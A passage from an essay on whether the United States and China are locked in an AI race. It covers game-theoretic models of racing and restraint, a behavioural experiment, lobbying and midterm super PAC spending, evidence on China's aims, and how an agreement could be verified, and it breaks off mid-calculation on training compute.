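Rivals sometimes escape a prisoner's dilemma by meeting repeatedly. Each cooperates as long as the other does and retaliates if the other stops. Game theorists have proved that this can work if both sides care enough about the future, the game has no fixed end, and each can see what the other does. In a preliminary paper, Dasdan doubts that AI development meets these conditions. A state that expects the winner's advantage to be permanent has little reason to fear retaliation afterwards.

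### Enmity, rivals and information

Economists and philosophers have built fuller models of the same problem. An early example, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), models several teams racing to build the first AI. It assumes that this AI will be so powerful that every team wants to finish first, even by skimping on safety. Each team decides once how much safety to give up, and the paper works out which choices are stable, meaning that no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

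*Racing to the Precipice* models a race in which extra teams and extra enmity (roughly, how much a team minds somebody else winning) can both increase the danger, especially if risk-taking matters more than skill. In the two-state example, the loser of a safe race has so far received nothing. If it kept 30, perhaps because the winner shared medicines and technology, the thresholds would fall from 163 and 270 to about 84 and 159. A disaster costing 100 would then be enough to make an agreement worth keeping. But if losing cost 50, because the winner could dictate terms, the thresholds would rise to 295 and 455. Governments can therefore make restraint easier by making defeat less bad, without changing anybody's mind about the danger of AI.

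More surprisingly, the three researchers found that the danger grows as the teams learn more about each other. One plausible reason is that a team that knows it is slightly behind can tell that a small cut in safety will put it in front, which it couldn't judge if it knew nothing about its rivals.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reach a nearly opposite conclusion about information, because the rivals in their model can respond to each other. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a stop to a maximum. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a steady pace, slower than that maximum. The firms face no risk while the leader is level with or behind this knowledge. Once the leader moves ahead of it, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good, and the risk per unit of time (the hazard) generally grows with the size of that lead.

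In one of their examples, a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own progress and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's, while safety advances at half the maximum speed. A firm that races instead of keeping level with safety makes an extra half unit of progress per unit of time. If its rival does the same, its profits grow faster by 0.5. If the rival's speed stays the same, they grow faster by 1. These two numbers are the thresholds for the hazard, which Fudenberg and Koh average over the whole race:

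- Below 0.5, the firms race, because even racing together pays better than pacing together.
- From 0.5 to 1, both racing and pacing are stable.
- Above 1, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races.

The middle range resembles the assurance game, except that the firms don't have to trust each other's good intentions. Each holds back because it expects that if it races, the other will too. If it expects the other to race anyway, it earns less by holding back. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up and then resumes racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. This small loss is enough to keep both firms racing, even though both would do better by pacing.

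Faster progress on safety, a higher risk and more patience all favour pacing in this model. Better safety science makes an agreement easier to keep but does not produce one, because racing can remain a stable outcome even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the teams choose only once, so information can only encourage them to race. The newer model's assumption that rivals can respond to each other suits states better, since states can usually change course. However, Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms, and say only that their results might apply to the United States and China.

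### A model of two states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask directly whether a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. Two states can each pause or race. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its system, at a cost *C* to both. They measure *C* against the value of a safe win, so a *C* of 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as winning is good. A state will pause alongside a pausing rival if

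*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *p* − 1.

*W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything). *p* is the chance that the state would lose if both states made the same choice. *B* measures how much racing improves the state's odds of winning, and falls with greater uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

If the two states are level, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty, the formula gives a threshold of about 1.6, close to the 1.63 in the two-state example. A state will pause even against a racing rival only when *C* reaches about 8.9. With twice as much uncertainty, the two thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2, because sprinting is less likely to bring victory. Confidence that superintelligence is within reach therefore encourages racing.

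Unevenly matched states may behave very differently from each other. Suppose one is so far ahead that it would win 95% of the time if both made the same choice. By the paper's formulas, it will pause whatever the cost of disaster, *C*, because its lead gives it room to. The state behind will keep racing until *C* reaches about 3.9, because cutting corners offers its only real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this scenario "Subversion". It suggests that if American chip controls widen the US lead, they may make Washington freer to slow down but Beijing less willing to.

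They also argue that states now see losing control of AI as more harmful than they once did, so a moratorium may be closer than people assume. Their evidence includes opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and the safety institutes that followed. But a government can set up an institute without giving the danger enough weight to change its policy, as Britain's did. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors, including Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. Its 15% risk estimate is a judgement based on expert surveys.

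### How much faster does competition make a race?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the effect of rivalry by modelling three AI companies during a "takeoff", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, competing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the same research effort for all three, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%.

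The gap arises because companies weigh delay differently in a race than under a common rule. A month's delay gives safety research more time but postpones everyone's profits. Under a common rule, the companies accept another month if it reduces the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A company in a race requires a reduction of 8.3 points, 33 times as much. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points of that figure, and another 0.5 points come from each company counting only its own share of the danger it creates. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for commercial leadership.

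States also tend to count only their own losses. If each government in the two-state example gave its rival's losses from a disaster the same weight as its own, both thresholds would halve, to about 82 and 135, just as they would if each feared its own losses twice as much.

Gan finds that restraint by one company achieves little. If one company slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on research only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring. Spending more on safety also helps less than one might hope, because companies would speed up their research too. If every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk would still be about 54%. But a common rule that delayed arrival by only a year would reduce the risk to 47%, so an agreement doesn't have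 to be extreme to be useful.

The number of competitors matters too. Two companies race with a 53% risk, three with 75% and four with 81%. This suggests that an agreement becomes more urgent as more countries reach the frontier, and it will also be harder to negotiate.

These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of the contest until racing companies chose the speed he had assumed. When he starts from a 25% risk instead, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%, and the contest explains less than half of the gap on average. The ratio between racing and restraint therefore depends heavily on the inputs. The finding that a lone company's sacrifice adds much less safety than a shared one is more robust, because it follows from the structure of the problem.

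### What people do when they play

The models assume that players calculate their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed 338 of them, most of whom completed the whole task. In the experiment, each participant ran a company that raced against one other company.

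In every round, the two players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more points immediately. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the company in front won 100 points, while a single round earned at most 2.4. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. This risk rose the more often it had chosen unsafe development, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

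The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would influence their choices. Neither prediction came true. Participants did choose the unsafe option more often when the maximum was only 10%, a condition the researchers added later.

The rival's previous move made more difference. In the main analysis of 2,888 decisions, an unsafe move by one player roughly doubled the odds of the other making one in the next round. But in the statistical model that the researchers had specified in advance, the effect was smaller and fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

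The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen the safe option, those who were behind were more likely to switch to the unsafe one. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). It did not hold for players who had just made an unsafe move. Fernández Domingos and Han only looked for the pattern after their original predictions had failed, so it still needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

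The game also lacked the shared danger that is central to the AI problem, since a setback hurt only the company that had taken the risk. The players were members of the public spending a few minutes on a website, not officials responsible for a country. The results make it plausible that unsafe behaviour spreads by imitation, but they provide little evidence about whether governments would respond to a common danger in the same way.

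### The case for competing

Supporters of competition can accept the logic of these models and still conclude that their country should race. If China will not hold back, American restraint means that China races alone. In the two-state example, this is worse for the state that holds back than a mutual race, unless the harm from a disaster is at least 2.7 times the value of the prize. After the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues report. It noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced a path to superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars in investment.

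A government may also race because it believes a large lead would let it be cautious later, when the systems are more dangerous. A country two years ahead can stop for a year to test its systems and still finish first, but one two weeks ahead cannot. Suppose that one state in the example would win 90% of the time whether it raced or not. Racing would then gain it nothing, and holding back would reduce the risk, so it should hold back however small *L* is. The frontrunner in Roussel and colleagues' model pauses for the same reason.

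It may also matter who wins. A government that expects its rival to be careless or tyrannical will count losing the race as a harm, and the higher thresholds of 295 and 455 then apply. It would still face a prisoner's dilemma even if the disaster were twice as bad as the prize is good. Such a government could consistently fear both AI and its rival, and race because it fears the rival more.

Delay also has dangers. In Gan's model, slowing down helps only because researchers learn how to make AI safer in the meantime. If they learned nothing, each extra month would just prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and even companies under a common rule would prefer to hurry.

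Another argument is that states could restrain each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction. A state has less reason to try for dominance if it knows its rival would sabotage the attempt. As Fudenberg and Koh summarise the proposal, the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

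Even an imperfect threat of sabotage could be enough. When a disaster means a loss of 100, racing alone has a payoff of 52 and mutual restraint 42.5. If the prospect of sabotage lowered the lone racer's chance of winning from 90% to below 78%, restraint would become the better reply to a restrained rival, turning the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game without a treaty or goodwill. But each state would have to notice the other's attempt in time, and its threat would have to be credible. Sabotage could also lead to war, which this calculation leaves out.

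### Could a race defeat its own purpose?

The argument for gaining a lead depends on the leader using it to improve safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader does so only when safety research is not too far behind. Otherwise, waiting for it to catch up would lose the firm so much profit and expose it to so much risk that the leader prefers to keep racing. A government that postpones caution until it has a comfortable lead might therefore find that safety research is too far behind for slowing down to seem worthwhile.

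According to Roussel and colleagues, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges the assumption that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work as well as the most capable people. A winner's lead might not last, for instance, if its rival could steal the technology. If the paper is right, *W*, the value of winning, is smaller than the racers believe, and a less harmful disaster would be enough to justify restraint.

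The two philosophers develop the argument with Matthew Rendall in their 2026 paper. A race exposes the country that starts it to three dangers: its rival may overtake it, the competition may lead to war, and people may lose control of AI altogether. The danger of war does not depend on superintelligence having the abilities predicted for it. If one government merely feared that AI would soon let the other find its missile submarines or block a nuclear attack, it might be quicker to strike first in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such capabilities, but answer that a mistaken fear can also start a war.

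Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. As Roussel and colleagues describe the argument, a race makes great-power war and loss of control so much more likely that rational states should see the situation as a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and choose mutual restraint. In the two-state example, the risk of war alone could turn the prisoner's dilemma into a problem of trust. At *L* = 100, a state gains 9.5 by racing against a restrained rival, and a 10% chance of a war in which it would lose 100 would cancel that gain.

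Together, these replies create a dilemma for supporters of a race. A modest advantage from superintelligence would not justify a large risk of disaster, while the prospect of lasting dominance would give rivals a strong reason to prevent it, perhaps by force. But the argument is not conclusive, because the advantage might be large enough to matter yet too gradual or uncertain to provoke an attack. Governments that compete over AI probably have this kind of advantage in mind.

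The replies also depend on what China intends. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet, and they urge the United States to avoid provoking it. If they are right, the United States has more influence over whether a race happens than its leaders usually admit. Unilateral restraint could leave the United States worse off if they are wrong, but unilateral safety work, which they also recommend, would still be useful.

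### What the models leave out

In most of these models, the race ends when somebody wins. But a country that came second could go on to build its own superintelligence, perhaps with less care, so a safe victory might not end the danger. Roussel and colleagues list this among the limitations of their work. They also gave states only two choices, although a real government could keep developing AI while spending more on safety. They expect this middle course to make sense only in very specific circumstances.

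Their model and the two-state example also assume that both governments consider a disaster equally bad. Suppose one sets *L* at 400 and the other at 100. The more worried government holds back whatever its rival does, so the rival races. By their own estimates, the worried government's payoff is −72 and its rival's is 52. A government that takes the warnings seriously may therefore have good reason to hide how worried it is, and a better reason to convince its rival of the danger. This would make shared scientific assessments valuable even if the more cautious government learned nothing new from them.

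Bargaining is also missing. Real governments can offer something for restraint, such as access to chips or a share of the benefits, and they can start with small steps that show whether the other side keeps its word. The 2025 truce over rare earths and blacklisted companies was a deal of this kind, though on a narrower subject.

Finally, the models that deal with states treat each one as a single person with fixed aims. Roussel and colleagues give the example of an American governing party that may choose policies against the country's long-term interest in order to win the next presidential election. Such a government could keep racing even where restraint would better serve the country.

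## What inside a country pushes its government to compete?

A party trying to win the next election is only one of the domestic groups that can push a government towards a race. Ministries disagree with one another, companies lobby them, and voters have different concerns from diplomats. The political scientist Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) explains how such divisions shape international agreements. It describes a two-level game in which a government must satisfy its foreign counterpart and its supporters at home at the same time.

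### Negotiating abroad and at home

Putnam imagines each leader negotiating at two tables, one with foreign leaders and the other with party figures, government agencies and interest groups at home. Both countries have to accept the same text, so if one parliament changes a clause, the negotiators must start again. A country's "win-set" is Putnam's term for the full range of agreements that its domestic groups would accept. A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

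Suppose the United States offers to sell China advanced chips if China lets inspectors into its data centres. The Chinese government could justify the inspections at home if it got at least 400,000 chips a year (the numbers here are invented), and the American government could justify selling up to 600,000, so they could agree on any number in between. If Congress lowers the American limit to 500,000, a deal is still possible, and it would probably be better for the United States, because its negotiators can truthfully say that Congress wouldn't accept more. If the limit falls to 300,000, no deal is possible, even if both leaders want one.

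An international agreement can fail at home without a vote. In Putnam's example, a government promises the International Monetary Fund that it will cut spending, but labour unions withhold the cooperation it needs. AI companies could block an agreement in a similar way, because a limit on training would depend on information that only they have. Less democratic governments also need acceptance at home. In 1930, for example, Japan's military had a special say over whether the country ratified a naval treaty.

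In most models of an AI race, a government breaks its word because it gains by cheating. Putnam adds involuntary defection, in which a leader makes a promise in good faith but cannot keep it. In the mid-1980s, German officials hesitated to coordinate economic policy with the United States because they doubted that President Reagan could get a promised budget cut through American politics. A Chinese negotiator has similar reasons to doubt American promises today. A treaty fails in the Senate unless two-thirds of the senators voting support it, and a new president can drop his predecessor's policy, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office.

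Domestic division can also help an agreement. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy, Japan to pursue faster growth, and the United States to let its oil prices rise to world levels. Putnam found that a faction in each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but was too weak to get it adopted without foreign pressure. American officials invited other governments to press them harder about oil imports. The three governments kept almost all their promises.

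Experts who want AI safeguards could play the same role in Washington and Beijing, but foreign signals can also weaken them. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Chinese participant there pointed out that the plan's opening words, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails.

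### Who gains from speed?

Developers gain from moving fast because customers and investors reward the best model. Chip makers sell more hardware, defence contractors win military work, and regions with data centres hope for construction jobs and tax revenue. Restraint would benefit almost everyone a little by making a disaster less likely, but nobody can identify the people it would save.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups in which each member has little. A safety rule might cost ten companies a billion dollars each and be worth 50 dollars to each of 340 million Americans. The public's gain of 17 billion dollars would exceed the companies' loss of 10 billion. But each company would readily spend a million dollars to stop the rule, while few people would give up a weekend to defend 50 dollars. For the same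 reason, Nvidia can treat lobbying as a minor expense. The company was recently worth about 6 trillion dollars, so a policy that raised its share price by 1% would be worth 60 billion to its owners.

The companies disagree, however, about chip exports. In 2025 Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Lisa Su, who runs the chip maker AMD, accepted controls on the most advanced chips but wanted to spread American technology around the world. Each position suits the speaker's company, since AMD sells chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use them. The government also stood to gain from sales to China, because it planned to take 15% of the revenue. Amodei and Su disagreed about how to beat China, and neither policy required American companies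 to slow down.

Officials disagree too, which is why Putnam recommends treating "the state" as a plural noun. The Commerce Department, which normally decides on export licences, relaxed the chip controls in January 2026. The Treasury then helped to write the stricter rule of November, which the law firm WilmerHale took as a sign of disagreement. Transformer reports that the Wall Street Journal had named the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that spring as the likely leader of AI talks with China. If WilmerHale is right, the Treasury took over part of the Commerce Department's policy on China while preparing to negotiate with China. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder which department's promises would last.

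France shows how quickly a single company can change a government's position. Once a country has its own AI developer, the cost of regulation falls on a company that its ministers know. In 2022 France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. About 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised 105 million euros. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, had been President Macron's minister for digital affairs, and he warned that the costs of complying "could kill Mistral". *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) uses this case to show that pressure from Trump cannot explain the whole retreat, because France changed course a year before his re-election.

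### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each spent more on federal lobbying between July and September 2026 than in any earlier quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the Washington watchdog group POGO, puts their combined spending at about 7.5 million dollars, up 61% from a year earlier. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) notes that the companies' own headline figures total only 5.79 million dollars because Nvidia uses a different accounting method from the other two. Older technology companies still spend more. Meta spent 5.9 million dollars in the same three months, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

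These totals do not measure opposition to regulation. According to the filings described in UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026), Anthropic lobbied on a bill about export controls, while OpenAI lobbied on safety oversight and on protection from antitrust law when companies share information. Competitors might well need that protection to coordinate on safety.

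Election spending also shows what the companies want. In the 2026 midterms, two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants light federal rules. Public First, which Amodei and other safety advocates fund, wants stricter ones. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million.

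The campaigners who complain that all the money opposes regulation are therefore wrong about these two networks, though they have a better case if you count the donors' other gifts. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million in the election cycle and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, mostly to Republicans. But people who give that much usually care about more than one issue, so AI was probably not their only reason.

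The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who had written New York's law on frontier AI and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Groups spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises the analysis in Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. He lost the Democratic primary in June. Legislators who saw this happen to a colleague may avoid the subject of AI, and their voting records wouldn't show it. But Bores thought the spending had drawn attention to AI.

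By the autumn the industry had become more cautious. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, but many of them had been expected to win anyway. In its most expensive gamble, Leading the Future and a closely linked group spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican senator for South Carolina. She lost, in a state that Trump had won by 18 points (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. Democrats did well across the country that night, so it is hard to tell from either network's results what its money achieved.

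### Is there really a race with China?

Technology companies have often used China as an argument against regulation. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Sacks told Transformer, calling this an open secret in Washington. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website that Andreessen Horowitz paid for claimed that a California bill on safety testing would let China take the lead. When OpenAI advised the Trump administration on its AI plan, it mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its request for looser copyright rules on training data.

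The argument could still be true even if it is useful to lobbyists. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, has worried about race talk since 2018, when *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that it might encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. In a 2025 article for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, went further and argued that China does not appear to be racing to AGI. They see a race between American companies, which justify it by pointing to China.

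Chinese policy documents mostly support them. The AI+ Initiative, China's main AI plan, aims to get industries to use AI and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI only to say that China will explore its "development paths". Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found that most influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, and they saw no sign of a large state project to build it. Transformer adds that such a project would need central control of the country's computing power, and that the government has made no concerted move to establish it.

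Chinese companies are harder to classify. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. But Zhipu had raised about 2 billion dollars in total, while Microsoft alone had put 13 billion into OpenAI. Several leading Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world, so they have less reason to rely solely on ever larger language models.

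This evidence has gaps. A government would not disclose a secret programme, and a company short of advanced chips may spend little because it has no choice. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for Chinese developers while they have fewer chips and less money. If so, a better supply of chips could change their plans. The Transformer article is also not independent confirmation, since its author co-wrote the underlying research with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

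Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" because acting on it could make it come true. The result would be a security dilemma that starts from a false belief. American officials who believe that China is racing would restrict its access to chips and refuse to discuss joint rules. Chinese officials would then listen less to advocates of safeguards and invest more, and the Americans would take that investment as proof that they were right. Verity Harding, who directs a Cambridge project on AI and geopolitics, sees the same danger. In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, she says the only rule of such a contest is "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up".

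Part of this cycle is already visible. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and Chinese retaliation as a snowball effect, and the 2025 exchange over rare earths fits. The last step, a Chinese crash programme, is less certain. If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right that China had not started one by 2025, then almost three years of chip controls and race talk had not provoked it.

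Others reply that the race is real whatever anyone intends. The historian Ferguson (2026) sees two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, slowed only by money and physical limits. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves write that the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek matched the performance of Western frontier models in 2024. A model that a Chinese company builds to run factories may also be good at finding weaknesses in software, and American planners cannot assume that China's army will ignore it.

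The reply also doesn't depend on one country winning permanently. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) popularised the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", a technological lead big enough to dominate the world. An essay for the Lowy Institute expresses doubt that AI will provide one. But a commenter in a discussion on the LessWrong forum, *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, argues that gradual economic and military gains look like even more reason to race. The commenter also finds racing deeply regrettable and wants countries to coordinate to end it.

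Legal scholars writing in Lawfare object that moving faster may not help. Competition in military AI has no end point, and rivals quickly copy and reverse-engineer the leader's discoveries, so racing ahead often speeds up the rivals too. This weakens the case for racing but doesn't remove it, because a lead of a few months could still matter in a crisis.

China and the United States are clearly competing for economic and military advantage, but the evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence is much weaker. A government that has not made superintelligence a goal would give up little by agreeing not to build it, and much more by accepting limits on chips or industrial AI. American politicians who assume that China wants superintelligence above all may therefore dismiss the limit that Beijing would find easiest to accept.

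### Why public caution has had little effect

Americans have become more worried about AI, but pollsters' questions capture different parts of the worry:

- **Harm.** Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll at the 2026 midterms said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit.
- **Importance.** 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, in exit polling cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.
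- **Money.** The think tank Data for Progress surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who had help from AI super PACs, as the Arabic news site Arab48 reports.

None of these questions asked voters whether they would accept slower progress, or whether the United States should make a deal with China. A voter who fears for her job could answer yes to all three and still want America to stay ahead. The 56% also probably overstates how much AI matters to voters, because it comes from a question about AI itself. Days before the election, HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) noted that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes.

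The anger that did sway elections was mostly local. In Texas and Ohio, where many data centres are being built, Democrats used voters' unease about the buildings to help defeat Republicans. A data centre makes a widely spread harm local, because people who live nearby can see it and worry about their electricity bills. People don't feel the risk of losing control of AI as directly. Politicians can also satisfy voters who live near data centres by making the companies pay for their own power, which would do little to slow AI development and nothing to bring an agreement with China closer.

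American institutions weaken the link further. The president, who directs foreign policy, was not on the ballot. A new Congress can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, as several Democrats have promised, but a law to slow AI would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

### How the states made safety law

State politicians have turned public caution into law more often than Congress has. In California, Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required companies to test powerful models before release, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after heavy lobbying. A year later, Newsom signed Wiener's less demanding bill, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Bores's law in New York, the RAISE Act, imposes similar duties from January 2027.

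Governors aren't responsible for the military balance with China, so the argument for racing is less effective at the state level. California and New York are too important for developers to leave, so their rules can change what a company does everywhere. But neither state's AI law limits how fast anyone may develop AI, and the US Constitution forbids states from making treaties.

The industry has responded mainly by asking Congress to override the states. According to Lawfare, supporters of a ban on state AI laws argued in 2025 advertisements that "we can't let China get the upper hand". The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. But the pressure has worked on some state politicians. Kraus notes that Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed one of the first major state AI laws in 2024 and supported a federal moratorium on such laws a year later.

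In November 2026 voters elected Wiener to the House of Representatives, along with Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's law. With Democrats in control of the House, they will find it easier to block a federal ban on state AI laws than to pass federal safety rules. Blocking the ban would still help diplomacy, because an American president who wanted to exchange incident reports with China could use the ones companies were already writing under state law.

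## Can an agreement be checked without exposing secrets?

If an American president gave China the incident reports that companies file in California, Chinese officials could not tell from the reports what the companies had left out. An agreement therefore needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others are keeping it. Roussel and colleagues concede that a lack of verification could block a moratorium on superintelligence even if the moratorium were in both states' interest. But a government that lets a rival's inspectors into its data centres may also reveal secrets the rival could steal or targets it could attack.

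### How much checking is enough?

In the two-state example, when a disaster would mean a loss of 100, each state expects 42.5 if both hold back and 52 if it races alone, so it gains by breaking a bare promise to hold back. Now suppose the rival has a probability *d* of discovering the cheating early and racing too, which leaves the cheat with 5. The expected value of cheating is then 52 − 47*d*, which falls below 42.5 once *d* exceeds about 20%. Checks this reliable turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

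The checks don't have to be perfect. When US Secretary of State George Shultz defended a missile treaty with the Soviet Union in 1988, he testified that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but that the treaty's successive layers of procedures would be enough (Harack, Trager and colleagues, *Verification for International AI Governance*, University of Oxford, 2025).

The 20% figure assumes that the rival responds to every violation it finds. If it responded to only half of them, the chance of detection would have to double to about 40%. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington usually hesitates to respond, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped in order to protect the diplomatic process. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, however, arms control is possible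 in tense periods as well as calm ones, and people often misunderstand the effects of violations.

### Why inspection can be too revealing

Countries rarely agree not to arm, even though doing so could save them a great deal of money. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, blame the need for monitoring. A state must reveal enough of its weapons programme to prove that it is complying, but not so much that it endangers its own security.

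The two-state example shows how this can rule out a deal. Mutual restraint is worth 37.5 more to each state than a mutual race (42.5 instead of 5). Suppose any inspection good enough to catch one cheat in five would also reveal secrets whose loss would lower the inspected state's payoff by 40. A weaker inspection would not deter cheating, and one this strong would take away more than the state gains from the agreement. Both states then race, although each would have kept its word if effective inspections had revealed less.

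According to Harack and colleagues, Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors in Iraq because he feared they would expose the security apparatus that protected him from foreign attack. The United States found no stockpiles of banned weapons when it invaded in 2003. A government that obstructs inspectors can therefore appear to be hiding a violation when it is protecting other secrets.

The treaty that bans biological weapons has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have had to examine civilian biotechnology companies and might have learned their trade secrets. Governments signed it anyway because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. They took chemical weapons more seriously and spent decades working out how to verify compliance before they agreed on a ban. A government that expects superintelligence to decide the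 balance of power will probably be at least as demanding about verification.

### What makes AI hard to inspect, and what makes it easier

Checking an AI agreement is difficult largely because AI is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) write in *Dual Use Deception* that states may want to limit a costly military competition without losing valuable civilian uses. A data centre can train a medical model and then a cyberweapon with the same chips and staff. Inspectors can recognise a missile by looking at it, but to recognise a forbidden model they have to examine the computation, which contains a company's most valuable secrets.

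Software is also easy to copy. An inspector who copies a model's weights has the finished product, whereas a photograph of a missile is not enough to build one. Easy copying also means that a government cannot prove it has deleted every copy of a banned model. Harack and colleagues write that, in general, a country can show it has a capability by using it but may need a great deal of evidence to show that it lacks one.

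Computing power is much easier to check because it depends on physical chips that developers need in large numbers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) therefore proposes a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of any model trained with more than a set amount of computation.

Suppose the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, the figure in California's SB 53. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so the training takes

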